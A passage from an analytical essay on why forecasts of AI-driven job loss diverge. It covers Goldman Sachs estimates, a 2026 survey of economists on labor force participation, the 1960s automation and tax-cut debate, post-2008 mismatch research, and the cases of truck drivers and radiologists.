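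Even the faster path wouldn't show that people were losing their jobs. A radiologist who uses AI on every scan counts as fully assisted and still has a job. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and the magazine Prospect reports that it now has 55 percent more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Mayo may have drawn patients from other hospitals, so its growth doesn't show that the whole profession grew.

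Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's confidence in their view. This is consistent with their argument, which concerns what happens after a model exists. But it means that only evidence from workplaces could prove them wrong, and by the time that evidence was clear, many people might already have lost their jobs. They concede that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

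## Why the forecasts diverge

Many of the forecasts predict different things over different periods, so they don't contradict each other. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Nine mention employment, but none gives an unemployment rate. Some estimate how many tasks AI could do, others estimate how many jobs are at risk, and one predicts that wages will collapse while everyone stays employed.

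### Exposure mistaken for job loss

In March 2023, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. They examined the tasks in more than 900 occupations, leaving out outdoor and physical labor. They estimated that about two-thirds of US occupations were exposed to some degree and that AI could do a quarter to a half of the work in those, or 17 to 33 percent of all work.

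The estimate counts work in full-time job equivalents. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four accountants, that counts as one job, although all four may keep theirs. Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* reported the estimate as a prediction that up to 300 million jobs could be lost. But Briggs and Kodnani had written that AI was more likely to complement most jobs than to replace them. For the United States, they expected it to replace about 7 percent of jobs, complement 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected.

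Even the 7 percent depends on a rule of thumb. Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI would probably replace a worker if it could do at least half of the job's tasks, and would help the worker if it could do 10 to 49 percent of them. A small change in what AI can do would move a job near the 50 percent cutoff from one group to the other.

Exposure doesn't show whether an occupation will grow or shrink. Neil Thompson of MIT explained why in a 2026 interview with Goldman Sachs. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the routes. That let many more people do the work, and pay fell. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, so fewer people could do the work that remained, and they earned more.

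### One bank, five numbers

Goldman Sachs has published some of the most alarming numbers in the debate and some of the most reassuring, and they all fit a single forecast.

| Goldman Sachs figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 300 million jobs worldwide | Work that AI could do, converted into full-time jobs |
| 25 percent of US work hours | Hours that AI could automate |
| 15 million US workers, or 9 percent | People who lose their positions over ten years |
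| Less than 1 percentage point | Rise in the US unemployment rate in any one year |
| Zero | Permanent net job loss |

The estimate of 9 percent dates from mid-2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in January the bank had expected AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs and raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points, or one million people, at its peak. In the bank's worse case, described in Faster, Please's *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*, AI spreads faster or displaces more labor than past technologies did, and unemployment rises by about 1.2 points.

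Displacing 15 million workers can lead to such a small rise in unemployment because the displacement happens over ten years. If each worker takes a year to find another job, the unemployment rate is about 0.9 percentage points higher, or 1.8 points if the same displacement happens over five years. The OECD's *Goldman Sachs Economist Warns AI May Displace 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) gives the number in its title but not the ten-year period.

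Briggs expects no permanent loss of jobs because US employers create about 30 million jobs a year and destroy about 29 million. A 5 percent increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade. A small increase would therefore be enough to offset the losses, but Briggs's reasoning doesn't establish that it will happen.

Briggs also said that AI is already lowering monthly US job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs. Gioino cited a similar Goldman Sachs figure without defining it. Given Briggs's description, it was probably a net figure, at least for industries already using AI.

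A forecast with a smaller number can be more pessimistic if it counts net rather than gross job losses. Daron Acemoglu told the bank that he expects net job losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years. Briggs's 9 percent is gross, and he expects new jobs to make up for it. If the United States lost 4 percent of its jobs, about 6.5 million, and everyone affected kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 8 percent.

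### Conditions and baselines

Some frightening figures come from models whose assumptions their builders may not believe. A model from the research group Epoch AI projects world economic growth of 30 percent a year by 2035, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he doesn't expect growth that fast in the next ten years. Korinek and Suh's scenario, in which wages fall by about 85 percent, assumes that within 20 years AI will be able to do everything people do. It also assumes full employment, so it can't be evidence for or against mass unemployment.

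Hopeful claims are also conditional. Tawil quotes David Autor, who argues that AI could restore middle-class jobs if people use it well and calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

Forecasters also measure change against different baselines. Suppose US employment would grow by 8 percent over ten years without AI, but with AI it ends up 5 percent below that level. Employment would still rise by 2.6 percent. One economist could correctly report that AI had destroyed millions of jobs, and another that the country had more jobs than ten years earlier.

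### Why losses can appear before new jobs

Forecasters who agree about the long run can still disagree about the next five years. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that established firms can cut jobs soon after a new technology arrives, while much of the new work comes from firms that don't exist yet. Founders need time to develop a product and find customers, and their unpaid hours don't appear in payroll statistics.

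They tested this on the spread of computers, using US Census data that sort firms by age. Firms that existed before 1978 employed 5.7 million fewer people in 1998 than in 1978. Firms that hired their first workers in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people by 1998, 42 percent of the total.

Those totals are weak evidence about the effect of computers, because existing firms as a group always lose ground to new ones over 20 years. Some close, and no new firm can join the group. A better test is whether the pattern was stronger in industries more exposed to automation. Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries, measuring exposure with 1980s patents and the occupations each industry employed. The table gives the difference associated with one standard deviation more exposure, a typical difference between industries.

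| Change in jobs since 1978, as a share of the industry's 1978 employment | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that existed before 1977 | −5.0 points (standard error 1.8) | −9.4 points (6.6) |
| Firms that began hiring in 1977 or later | +0.8 points (1.3) | +5.9 points (7.2) |

The early job losses are clear, but the later gains are smaller than their margin of error, so the data are consistent with new firms replacing all the lost jobs or none of them.

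Esposito and Zhang then simulated a 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency. If the improvement arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent and recover after about three years. If it spreads over seven years, hours fall by only 0.2 percent, reach their low point in the fourth year and recover in the seventh. Statistics that register new work one to three years late would show a dip of 0.6 to 1.0 percent in the slow case, and recovery after 8 to 12 years. In year five, those statistics would still show job losses that had mostly ended.

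In the model, wages always adjust, so nobody is involuntarily unemployed, and people keep reviewing AI's work. Both assumptions favor recovery. The two researchers work at micro1, which recruits people to train AI systems and so has an interest in the idea that AI creates new work.

One study of payroll data for 72 industries up to early 2026 found no significant difference between industries more and less exposed to AI. According to the study, this result is consistent with AI spreading slowly or having no effect at all. Research cited in the study found that AI had raised the number of new businesses by 10 to 20 percent in the industries where it helps founders most.

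Optimists can use the timing argument to explain away almost any bad news by saying that the new jobs are still coming. The argument is testable only with a deadline, which in Esposito and Zhang's slow case would be about 12 years at most.

### The disagreements that remain

Tawil finds that forecasters who count the same thing over the same period still disagree on two questions. The first is how fast AI will improve and how much barriers will slow its adoption. The second is how much new work AI will create, and how soon.

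| Tawil's name for the group | When AI will reliably do many work tasks | How strongly new jobs will appear |
|---|---|---|
| The alarmed, such as Amodei and Korinek | Within 5 to 10 years | Weakly |
| The patient, such as Narayanan and Kapoor | In more than 10 years | Moderately |
| The excited, such as Andreessen | Views vary | Strongly |

Evidence from individual companies doesn't settle the dispute about new work. Tawil cites a study in which Finnish firms that adopted automation technology between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23 percent, largely because they used the machines to make new products. But those firms may have grown by taking business from their rivals, as the Mayo Clinic may have, so the result doesn't show that total employment rises.

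Tawil also notes that the groups could each be right in turn. Slow adoption could protect jobs for years, until a breakthrough removed the obstacle to adoption and workers lost their jobs quickly.

His scheme leaves out the size of the workforce. It puts Autor among the excited because he thinks AI could create good jobs, but Autor's forecast that rich countries will run out of workers is based on births and immigration. Amodei could accept all of Autor's population figures and still expect mass unemployment.

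### A survey of 560 people

The best evidence on why forecasters differ comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers asked 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

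Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all the work of paralegals, clerks and customer service agents. Robots can help in any home or factory.

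The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely employers use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent probability, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent. The table combines the two groups of AI specialists, as Karger and colleagues usually do.

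| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Participation rate in 2050 | Participation rate in 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Tawil drew on this survey to argue that economists expect great progress in AI but no dramatic change in the economy. The median economist forecast growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.4 percent recently, and unemployment of 5 percent in both 2030 and 2050. In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technologies take decades to spread. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected 6 percent unemployment. The AI specialists expected 8 percent by 2050, still below Amodei's range.

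Whether a forecast is "near trend" depends on which trend it is compared with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, notes that the Congressional Budget Office expects a labor force participation rate of about 62.2 percent in 2050. The economists' ordinary forecast is almost four points lower, which means about 10 million fewer people in the labor force.

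The survey by Karger and colleagues has weaknesses. They contacted 4,866 experts, and only 121 are in the final sample. Just 35 percent of the economists were based in North America, although the questions were about the United States. Reweighting the answers to correct for this made little difference to the main results. The survey also closed before much of the AI progress of 2026.

### Ageing and displacement in a single forecast

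The forecast of 55 percent participation contains both a shrinking supply of workers and displacement by AI. Karger and colleagues separated them by comparing scenarios:

1. In February 2026 the participation rate was 62.0 percent. In the rapid scenario, economists expect 55.0 percent by 2050, a fall of 7.0 points.
2. In the slow scenario, where AI should displace few people, they expect 59.2 percent. Ageing and other trends therefore account for a fall of 2.8 points.
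3. The remaining 4.2 points, or 60 percent of the fall, come from AI. With about 270 million adults, that is 11 million people.

Karger and colleagues round these results to "roughly half" and 10 million lost jobs because the method is imprecise. They caution that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress would differ in other ways too. The slow scenario includes some automation, so the calculation may understate AI's effect.

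By the same method, ageing and other trends would remove about 7.6 million people from the labor force. A demographer could cite the survey as evidence of a coming worker shortage, and Amodei could cite it as evidence of displacement. In the scenario where AI replaces workers, Indeed Hiring Lab attributed nearly three-quarters of lost jobs to demography, but its forecast runs only to 2032, which gives AI less time to spread.

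Most of the displacement in this forecast would not appear in the unemployment rate because, as in the imaginary town, people who lose their jobs would mostly stop looking for work. With participation at 55 percent and unemployment at 6 percent, 51.7 percent of adults would have jobs, compared with 59.3 percent in October 2026.

People might not all be worse off in the rapid scenario. Economists expect the economy in 2050 to be 25 percent larger than in their ordinary forecast, and workers' share of income to be 45 percent instead of 50. Total pay would then be about 13 percent higher and shared among about 7 percent fewer workers. This estimate is rough because it multiplies separate median forecasts, but it is very different from the collapse in wages that Korinek and Suh modeled. Some people might retire early because their families were richer, but the economists' explanations more often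 mentioned AI taking jobs.

The same survey also contains a version of the mismatch forecast. In the rapid scenario, economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46 to 57 percent of the labor force by 2050 and blue-collar jobs to shrink from 13 to 8 percent. They expect the white-collar share to stay at about 20 percent, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning about office work.

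### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

In his 2025 post, Cunningham concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks economists who made the same assumptions about AI would reach similar conclusions. The forecasts he collected range from 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year (Acemoglu) to 30 (Epoch AI). Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that automating 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, will be profitable within ten years. In Epoch AI's model, AI automates most tasks within two decades.

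Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the economists' forecasts differed and where the differences came from. They used variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because variance can be divided into parts that add up to the total.

| Source of the spread | Participation rate, 2050 | Unemployment rate, 2050 | GDP growth, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 56.7% | 73.7% | 78.7% |
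| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 39.7% | 25.3% | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.5% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely each scenario is | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. When they did disagree, it was far more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about whether AI would reach that level.

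The last row is so small partly because the scenarios don't differ much in their expected results. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7 and 20 percent. Participation in 2050 is 4.2 points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7 to 20 percent lowers the forecast by only about half a point.

The split may be less clean than it looks in the table. Two people imagining the rapid scenario may have different machines in mind, especially different robots. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because most of those who departed from the scenario did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so if one economist expects AI to keep improving quickly until 2050 and another expects it to stall, the table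 counts their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economic effects. The 2030 results avoid that problem and support the same conclusion.

Cunningham and the survey can both be right, because they cover different groups of people. His list includes models built to explore full automation, while the survey covers economists who mostly think rapid progress is unlikely. Amodei and Narayanan disagree about both AI and its effects.

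But the survey undermines Cunningham's idea that economists would converge if they agreed about AI. The median economist still forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year in 2050 when told to assume that machines surpass people at most tasks, against about 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical charts in the survey. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April, Cunningham (2026) admits that he had never really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did.

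A separate panel of experts, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but made nearly the same economic forecasts. If economists raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and changed nothing else, their forecast for labor force participation in 2050 would fall by only about 1.4 points, or 4 million people. Their typical range for the rapid scenario alone is much wider, from 45.5 to 61 percent, a difference of about 42 million people. They think this range has an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure.

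## How earlier pairs of opposite forecasts turned out

In the early 1960s, Americans heard that automation would put millions of people out of work, that educated workers would soon be scarce, and that a tax cut would prevent both. Congress then cut taxes, so the decade was close to an experiment testing these forecasts.

The debate began with a slow rise in unemployment. The rate averaged 4 percent from 1947 to 1953 and 5.5 percent from 1954 to 1963, and each recovery ended with more people out of work than the one before. *Can We Predict the Jobs & Skills Needed for the AI Era?* (Thierer, 2023) gives examples of the alarm. In February 1961, *Time* reported job experts' fear that "automation may prevent the economy from creating enough new jobs". In July 1963, *Life* printed "Point of no return for everybody" on its cover.

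### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, the leaders of both parties in Congress and the Secretary of Labor. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee wrote that cybernation gave the economy almost unlimited productive capacity and needed less and less human labor.

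The committee cited evidence that would look familiar in 2026. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963. A durable machine could cost as little as a third of the annual wages of the worker it replaced. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had supplied only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". The committee also distrusted the unemployment rate, because many people had given up looking for work. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs, twice the official count of the unemployed.

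The committee concluded that a permanent jobless class was forming. It expected private employers to add no significant number of jobs in the coming years if automation spread to services. It gave no dates, and wrote that no responsible observer would try to describe the exact pace. Because it thought the link between jobs and income was breaking, it asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income.

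The memorandum's forecast of permanent joblessness was wrong. About 70 million Americans had jobs in 1964, compared with 163.6 million in October 2026, and the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026. The committee's productivity figure of 3.5 percent a year was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because output per hour in the private economy grew by about 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Output per hour doubles in 22 years at 3.2 percent and in 20 years at 3.5 percent, a difference too small to indicate a new era of production.

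One of the committee's arguments is harder to dismiss. The committee estimated that military and space spending employed 6 to 8 million people directly and at least as many indirectly. If those 12 to 16 million people had joined the 4 million already out of work, unemployment would have been four or five times as high. A boom fed by military spending soon followed, so the committee could have replied that the boom hid the problem.

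### A shortage of educated workers

Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, thought technology had "twisted" demand away from workers with little schooling and toward workers with a lot. Farms were cutting jobs while schools, hospitals and research laboratories were hiring. His *Negro Unemployment* (1966) gives the example of manufacturing, which had about as many workers in early 1965 as in 1953, but a million fewer in blue-collar jobs and a million more in white-collar ones.

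From this he forecast that if the government stimulated the economy, employers would run out of educated workers before unemployment fell very far below 5 percent. Less educated people would still be out of work, and competition for educated workers would push up wages and prices. His forecast combined a surplus of workers with a shortage, much like Gudell's for AI.

The MIT economist Robert Solow quoted that forecast and disputed it in a 1964 lecture to a Swedish audience. The lecture appears in U.S. Congress' *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965). Killingsworth had pointed out that between 1950 and 1962 unemployment rose among men with twelve years of schooling or less and fell from 2.2 to 1.4 percent among male college graduates. Solow found it implausible that a shortage of graduates could hold back the whole economy, since other industrial countries had a smaller share of graduates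 than the United States and much less unemployment. He also argued that when applicants are plentiful, employers can insist on a degree for jobs that don't need one, so some graduates could move to harder work once demand picked up.

The government's economists blamed weak spending, as they already had in a dispute with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. TIME's *Two Kinds of Unemployment* (1961) describes the Federal Reserve's chairman, William McChesney Martin, warning that heavy stimulus would cause inflation without curing "structural" unemployment, the term then used for mismatch. President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers answered that the real cause was "inadequate demand".

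Walter Heller, who led the council, made the same argument to the Senate in October 1963 (Heller (1963), in *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower*). He and his colleagues argued that under a progressive income tax, revenue grows faster than government spending during a recovery, and the resulting drain on purchasing power stops the recovery before everyone has work. They expected a large tax cut to bring unemployment down to 4 percent and to help the worst-off groups most.

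The three views made different predictions about the same event:

| View | What should follow a large tax cut |
|---|---|
| Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution | Demand still fails to keep up with the machines, and the task gets harder every year |
| Killingsworth | Unemployment falls to somewhat below 5 percent, then shortages of educated workers stop it |
| Heller | Unemployment falls to 4 percent, and the groups with the most unemployment gain the most |

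### What happened after the tax cut

Congress passed the tax cut, worth about $13 billion, early in 1964, when the unemployment rate was 5.4 percent. The rate was still about 5 percent at the end of that year, but it fell to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965 and to a low of 3.3 percent early in 1969.

Congress had also set up a commission of business leaders, union leaders and academics to study automation. Unemployment fell from 5.1 percent when the law creating the commission passed to 4.0 percent when its members finished their work. In February 1966 they published *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, 1966), which rejected the idea of a coming glut of productivity and blamed a decade of high unemployment on "passive public policy".

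They explained changes in unemployment by comparing how fast output grew with how fast it needed to grow. Output per worker-hour across the whole economy was growing by about 2.8 percent a year, and they expected the labor force to grow by 1.9 percent a year. Average working hours were shrinking by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. Output therefore had to grow by a little over 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. It grew by only 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, so unemployment rose. From 1960 to 1965 it grew by about 4.6 percent a year, and unemployment fell. Of the three rates, machines affected only the growth in output per worker-hour, which had not changed much.

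The commission also looked at who had gained during 1965:

| Schooling | Unemployment rate before | Unemployment rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% | −1.7 points |
| High school, no further education | 4.8% | 4.1% | −0.7 points |
| College | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |

Contrary to what Killingsworth's forecast implied, total employment rose by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965 even though almost no graduates were left to hire, and the least educated gained most.

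The commission explained the pattern by picturing the labor market as a line, with the people employers find most attractive at the front. If 100 people are in line for 94 jobs, the six at the back are unemployed. They will probably have the least schooling, so a lack of schooling will look like the problem. If employers create two more jobs, two of those six get work without learning anything new. If instead all six earn diplomas and the number of jobs stays at 94, some of them may move up the line and find work, but they push others to the back, and six people are still unemployed.

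Solow had collected similar cases abroad. In Australia, unemployment reached 3 percent in September 1961, and by early 1963 people were saying that growth couldn't reduce it much further. By October 1963 unemployment was below 1.5 percent. Vacancies had risen from under 0.45 to 0.75 percent of the workforce, so Australia had moved along its Beveridge curve as it would in any recovery.

Denmark's case is more striking. In the 1950s its government blamed unemployment on structural problems and tried training programs and incentives for factories to move to rural areas, with little success. Then a better trade balance allowed it to stimulate the economy. Unemployment fell from 7.8 percent in the spring of 1957 to 1.5 percent in the autumn of 1962, and among unskilled workers from 13.5 to 2.6 percent. The difference in seasons exaggerates the change somewhat. The unskilled rate was about 1.7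 times the overall rate at both dates, so unskilled workers' relative disadvantage had not changed.

### Killingsworth's reply

Killingsworth (1979), in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, complained that economists had credited the tax cut with everything that happened between 1964 and 1969. The Vietnam War had taken many young men out of the civilian labor force and led others to enroll in college. The government had also changed its definitions. From 1965 it counted people in certain subsidized work and training programs as employed, although it had counted people in similar programs in the 1930s as unemployed. He estimated the effects on the unemployment rate by 1969:

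| Cause | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| The draft, including men it led to enroll in college | −0.9 points |
| Counting people in work programs as employed, and expanding the programs | −0.5 points |
| Other changes of definition in 1967 | −0.2 points |
| Everything else, including the tax cut | −0.5 points |
| Total fall, from 5.4 to 3.3 percent | −2.1 points |

He argued that without the first three causes, the rate would not have fallen below about 4.9 percent, almost exactly the level where he had predicted it would stop falling.

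Killingsworth's estimate is a useful correction, but it doesn't show that the forecast was right. His figures are for 1969, and unemployment had already fallen to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, before the 1967 definitions came in. If the work programs were already lowering the rate by their full half point, it would have been 4.6 percent without them. Getting back to 4.9 percent would require the draft to have lowered unemployment by another 0.3 points that early in the war. That is possible, but he gives no estimate for 1965.

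Killingsworth and Solow also classified the same facts differently, and unemployment figures could not settle that part of their disagreement. Solow called unemployment structural only if it remained after demand rose. By that definition, a government that hires unemployed teenagers is adding demand, and the jobs show that the teenagers were employable. Killingsworth saw the same jobs as a remedy for mismatch, because the government aimed them at people whom private employers had passed over.

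Killingsworth had a stronger point about employment. He reported that the number of less-educated men with jobs fell between 1965 and 1969, during a boom. If those men had stopped looking for work, their unemployment rate could have fallen while their prospects got worse. But the number with jobs could also have fallen because the group was shrinking. Workers with eight years of schooling or less made up 37.9 percent of the adult labor force in 1952 and 23.4 percent in 1965, as older people retired and better-educated ones replaced them. Killingsworth doesn't report the share of less-educated men who had jobs, which would show whether he was right.

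Killingsworth also accused his opponents of testing a claim nobody had made. Economists working for Congress had calculated what each occupation's unemployment rate should have been if the patterns of 1948 to 1957 had continued. In 1962, unemployment was 0.4 percentage points higher than expected among unskilled laborers, 0.4 points lower among semiskilled workers, and as expected among skilled craftsmen. The economists took this as proof that mismatch had not increased. Killingsworth answered that he had never dated the change to 1957 and thought it had been building since the Second World War. Unemployment among Black workers partly supports him. Their rate was about 60 percent above the white rate in 1948 and more than double it by 1954, and the ratio hardly moved after that. But whatever had happened to Black workers by 1954 can't explain why overall unemployment was higher after 1957.

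There was some sign of the shortages he predicted. The commissioner of labor statistics titled his comment on the December 1965 job figures "Emerging Shortages and Residual Surpluses" (Joint Economic Committee 1966), and the commission warned that inflation was becoming a danger. But shortages at 4.1 percent unemployment are less surprising than shortages at 5 percent, since most booms end with shortages. The United States had no count of vacancies, which would have helped to tell a twisted labor market from a busy one. Solow used help-wanted advertisements instead and found no clear sign that the Beveridge curve had shifted outward.

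When the war wound down, unemployment rose again. In July 1978 it was 5.7 percent, nearly the same as in October 1963, and the new chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers was calling for programs aimed at structural problems. Killingsworth saw this as vindication but admitted that the totals alone proved nothing. They could as easily reflect the oil shocks and recessions of the 1970s.

The evidence from the 1960s therefore counts heavily against a permanent shortage of jobs and the idea that mismatch kept unemployment from falling below 5 percent. It doesn't show that mismatch was unimportant to the people it affected. After the war, farm output per hour grew 5.7 percent a year while farm output grew only 1.4 percent, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress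 wrote that too many of those who left had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto. Its members didn't think higher spending would be enough for everyone, and recommended that the government act as employer of last resort for people who still couldn't find work.

They also wrote that if unemployment crept up again, it would be the fault of public policy and not of technology. Since policy could always have been different, no rise in unemployment could have proved their forecast wrong.

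### After the 2008 financial crisis

The argument returned almost unchanged after the financial crisis. In 2010 Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, said that firms had jobs but couldn't find suitable workers, and that the central bank could do little about it. Vacancies had risen while unemployment stayed very high. Other economists thought that spending was still too low. Peter Cappelli doubted that suitable workers were missing, and blamed unfilled jobs on employers' low pay and unrealistic demands.

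By then the United States had the vacancy data that Solow lacked, and the economists Ayşegül Şahin, Joseph Song, Giorgio Topa and Giovanni Violante used them to measure mismatch. They asked how many more people employers would have hired if the unemployed had searched in the right places.

In a simplified version of the method, each industry's hires in a quarter equal half the square root of job-seekers times vacancies. Construction has 80 seekers and 20 vacancies, and health care has 20 seekers and 80 vacancies, so each hires 20 people, or 40 in total. If 60 of the construction seekers could look for work in health care instead, construction would hire 10 people and health care 40, or 50 in total. Mismatch has therefore prevented ten hires, a fifth of the possible total. Adding up these lost hires over time gives the amount of unemployment that mismatch causes.

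Şahin and her colleagues found that mismatch between job-seekers and vacancies across industries and occupations explained only a minority of the rise in unemployment, and that geographic mismatch explained essentially none of it. So Kocherlakota had identified a real problem but not the main one. The method compares job-seekers with existing vacancies, so it can't count jobs that employers would have created if suitable workers had been available.

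Unemployment kept falling for a decade, and in 2019 it was the lowest in about half a century. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs had also returned to roughly its pre-crisis level, so the fall was not just due to people giving up looking for work. If lack of skills had been the main obstacle to employment, unemployment should have stopped falling much earlier.

### Opposite forecasts for the same year

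Some later pairs share a target date. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, estimated that automation could displace hundreds of millions of people worldwide by 2030. In 2018 the executive recruiting firm Korn Ferry forecast a global shortage of tens of millions of skilled workers by the same year.

The two forecasts are compatible. McKinsey counted gross displacement and expected most economies to create enough new jobs to make up for it, while Korn Ferry counted unfilled demand for people with particular skills. McKinsey's count could include a laid-off clerk in one country, and Korn Ferry's a missing engineer in another. Both forecasts will be hard to check in 2030, because no statistical agency counts the people whom automation displaces worldwide, and Korn Ferry's shortage depends on what employers would have done if more workers had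 been available. Korn Ferry also sells help with finding scarce talent, so its warning should be treated with the same caution as those of other recruitment companies.

In 2012, McKinsey forecast that by 2020 the world would have too few highly educated workers and too many with little education. The pandemic closed much of the world economy that year, so the 2020 unemployment figures are almost useless for judging whether workers' skills matched the available jobs. The recovery in the United States went against the forecast, since the worst shortages of 2022 were of low-wage workers. But one country's experience can't refute a global forecast, and those shortages were partly due to a collapse in immigration, which could not have been predicted from education levels.

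More recent academic forecasts show the same contrast. The economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland 2019) found that this estimate did little to predict which occupations would shrink. In 2020 an MIT task force forecast that industrialized countries would have more job openings than workers over the next two decades, and that robots would help fill the gap. Thierer, who writes for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, quotes the task force approvingly. He also doubts that anyone can predict which jobs will exist, a doubt that applies to forecasts of shortage as much as to forecasts of displacement.

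### Truck drivers

In the mid-2010s, truck driving attracted both forecasts. Many commentators expected driverless trucks to eliminate the job, one of the most common in the United States, within a few years. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, warned year after year of a growing shortage of drivers.

The forecast that automation would displace truck drivers was at least too early. Driverless trucks began regular commercial runs on Texas highways only in 2025. Highway driving is also the easiest part of a trip to automate, and drivers do much else, including loading, inspections and driving on city streets.

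The shortage forecast has a different flaw. In 2019 the economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco reported in the *Monthly Labor Review*, the journal of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that the market for drivers worked about as well as the markets for other blue-collar jobs, and that higher pay should attract more drivers. The companies that complain most of a shortage run long-distance routes, where drivers spend many nights away from home and quit at very high rates. Many of these drivers move to another trucking company, which leaves their old employer with a vacancy but doesn't reduce the number of drivers in the industry.

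A shortage exists only if vacancies would remain after pay and conditions improved, though a company that always has vacancies can sincerely believe there is one. Drivers' pay could rise while automation is still confined to a few routes, which would give companies more reason to buy driverless trucks. The shortage would speed up the displacement of drivers, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of ageing and robots.

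### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would read medical images better than doctors within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, AI systems read many kinds of scan very well, yet the Mayo Clinic, which uses them heavily, employs far more radiologists than it did in 2016.

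Hinton mostly misjudged what the job involves. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare the result with the patient's history, discuss it with other doctors, perform some procedures and take legal responsibility. When reading a scan takes less time, hospitals can order more scans. If demand is elastic enough, they then need more radiologists, just as cheaper tax returns could create jobs for accountants. Ageing populations also increase demand, independently of AI.

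His advice could have caused a shortage if students had taken it. An American radiologist trains for about nine years after college, so if students starting medical school in 2016 had avoided radiology, hospitals would have had fewer new radiologists from about 2025. Most students ignored him. A false forecast of surplus does more damage in an occupation with such long training than in truck driving, where a newcomer can qualify in weeks. Long training also makes a false forecast of shortage harmful, because it can leave people with years of training they can't use.

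### Why these cases are not a sample

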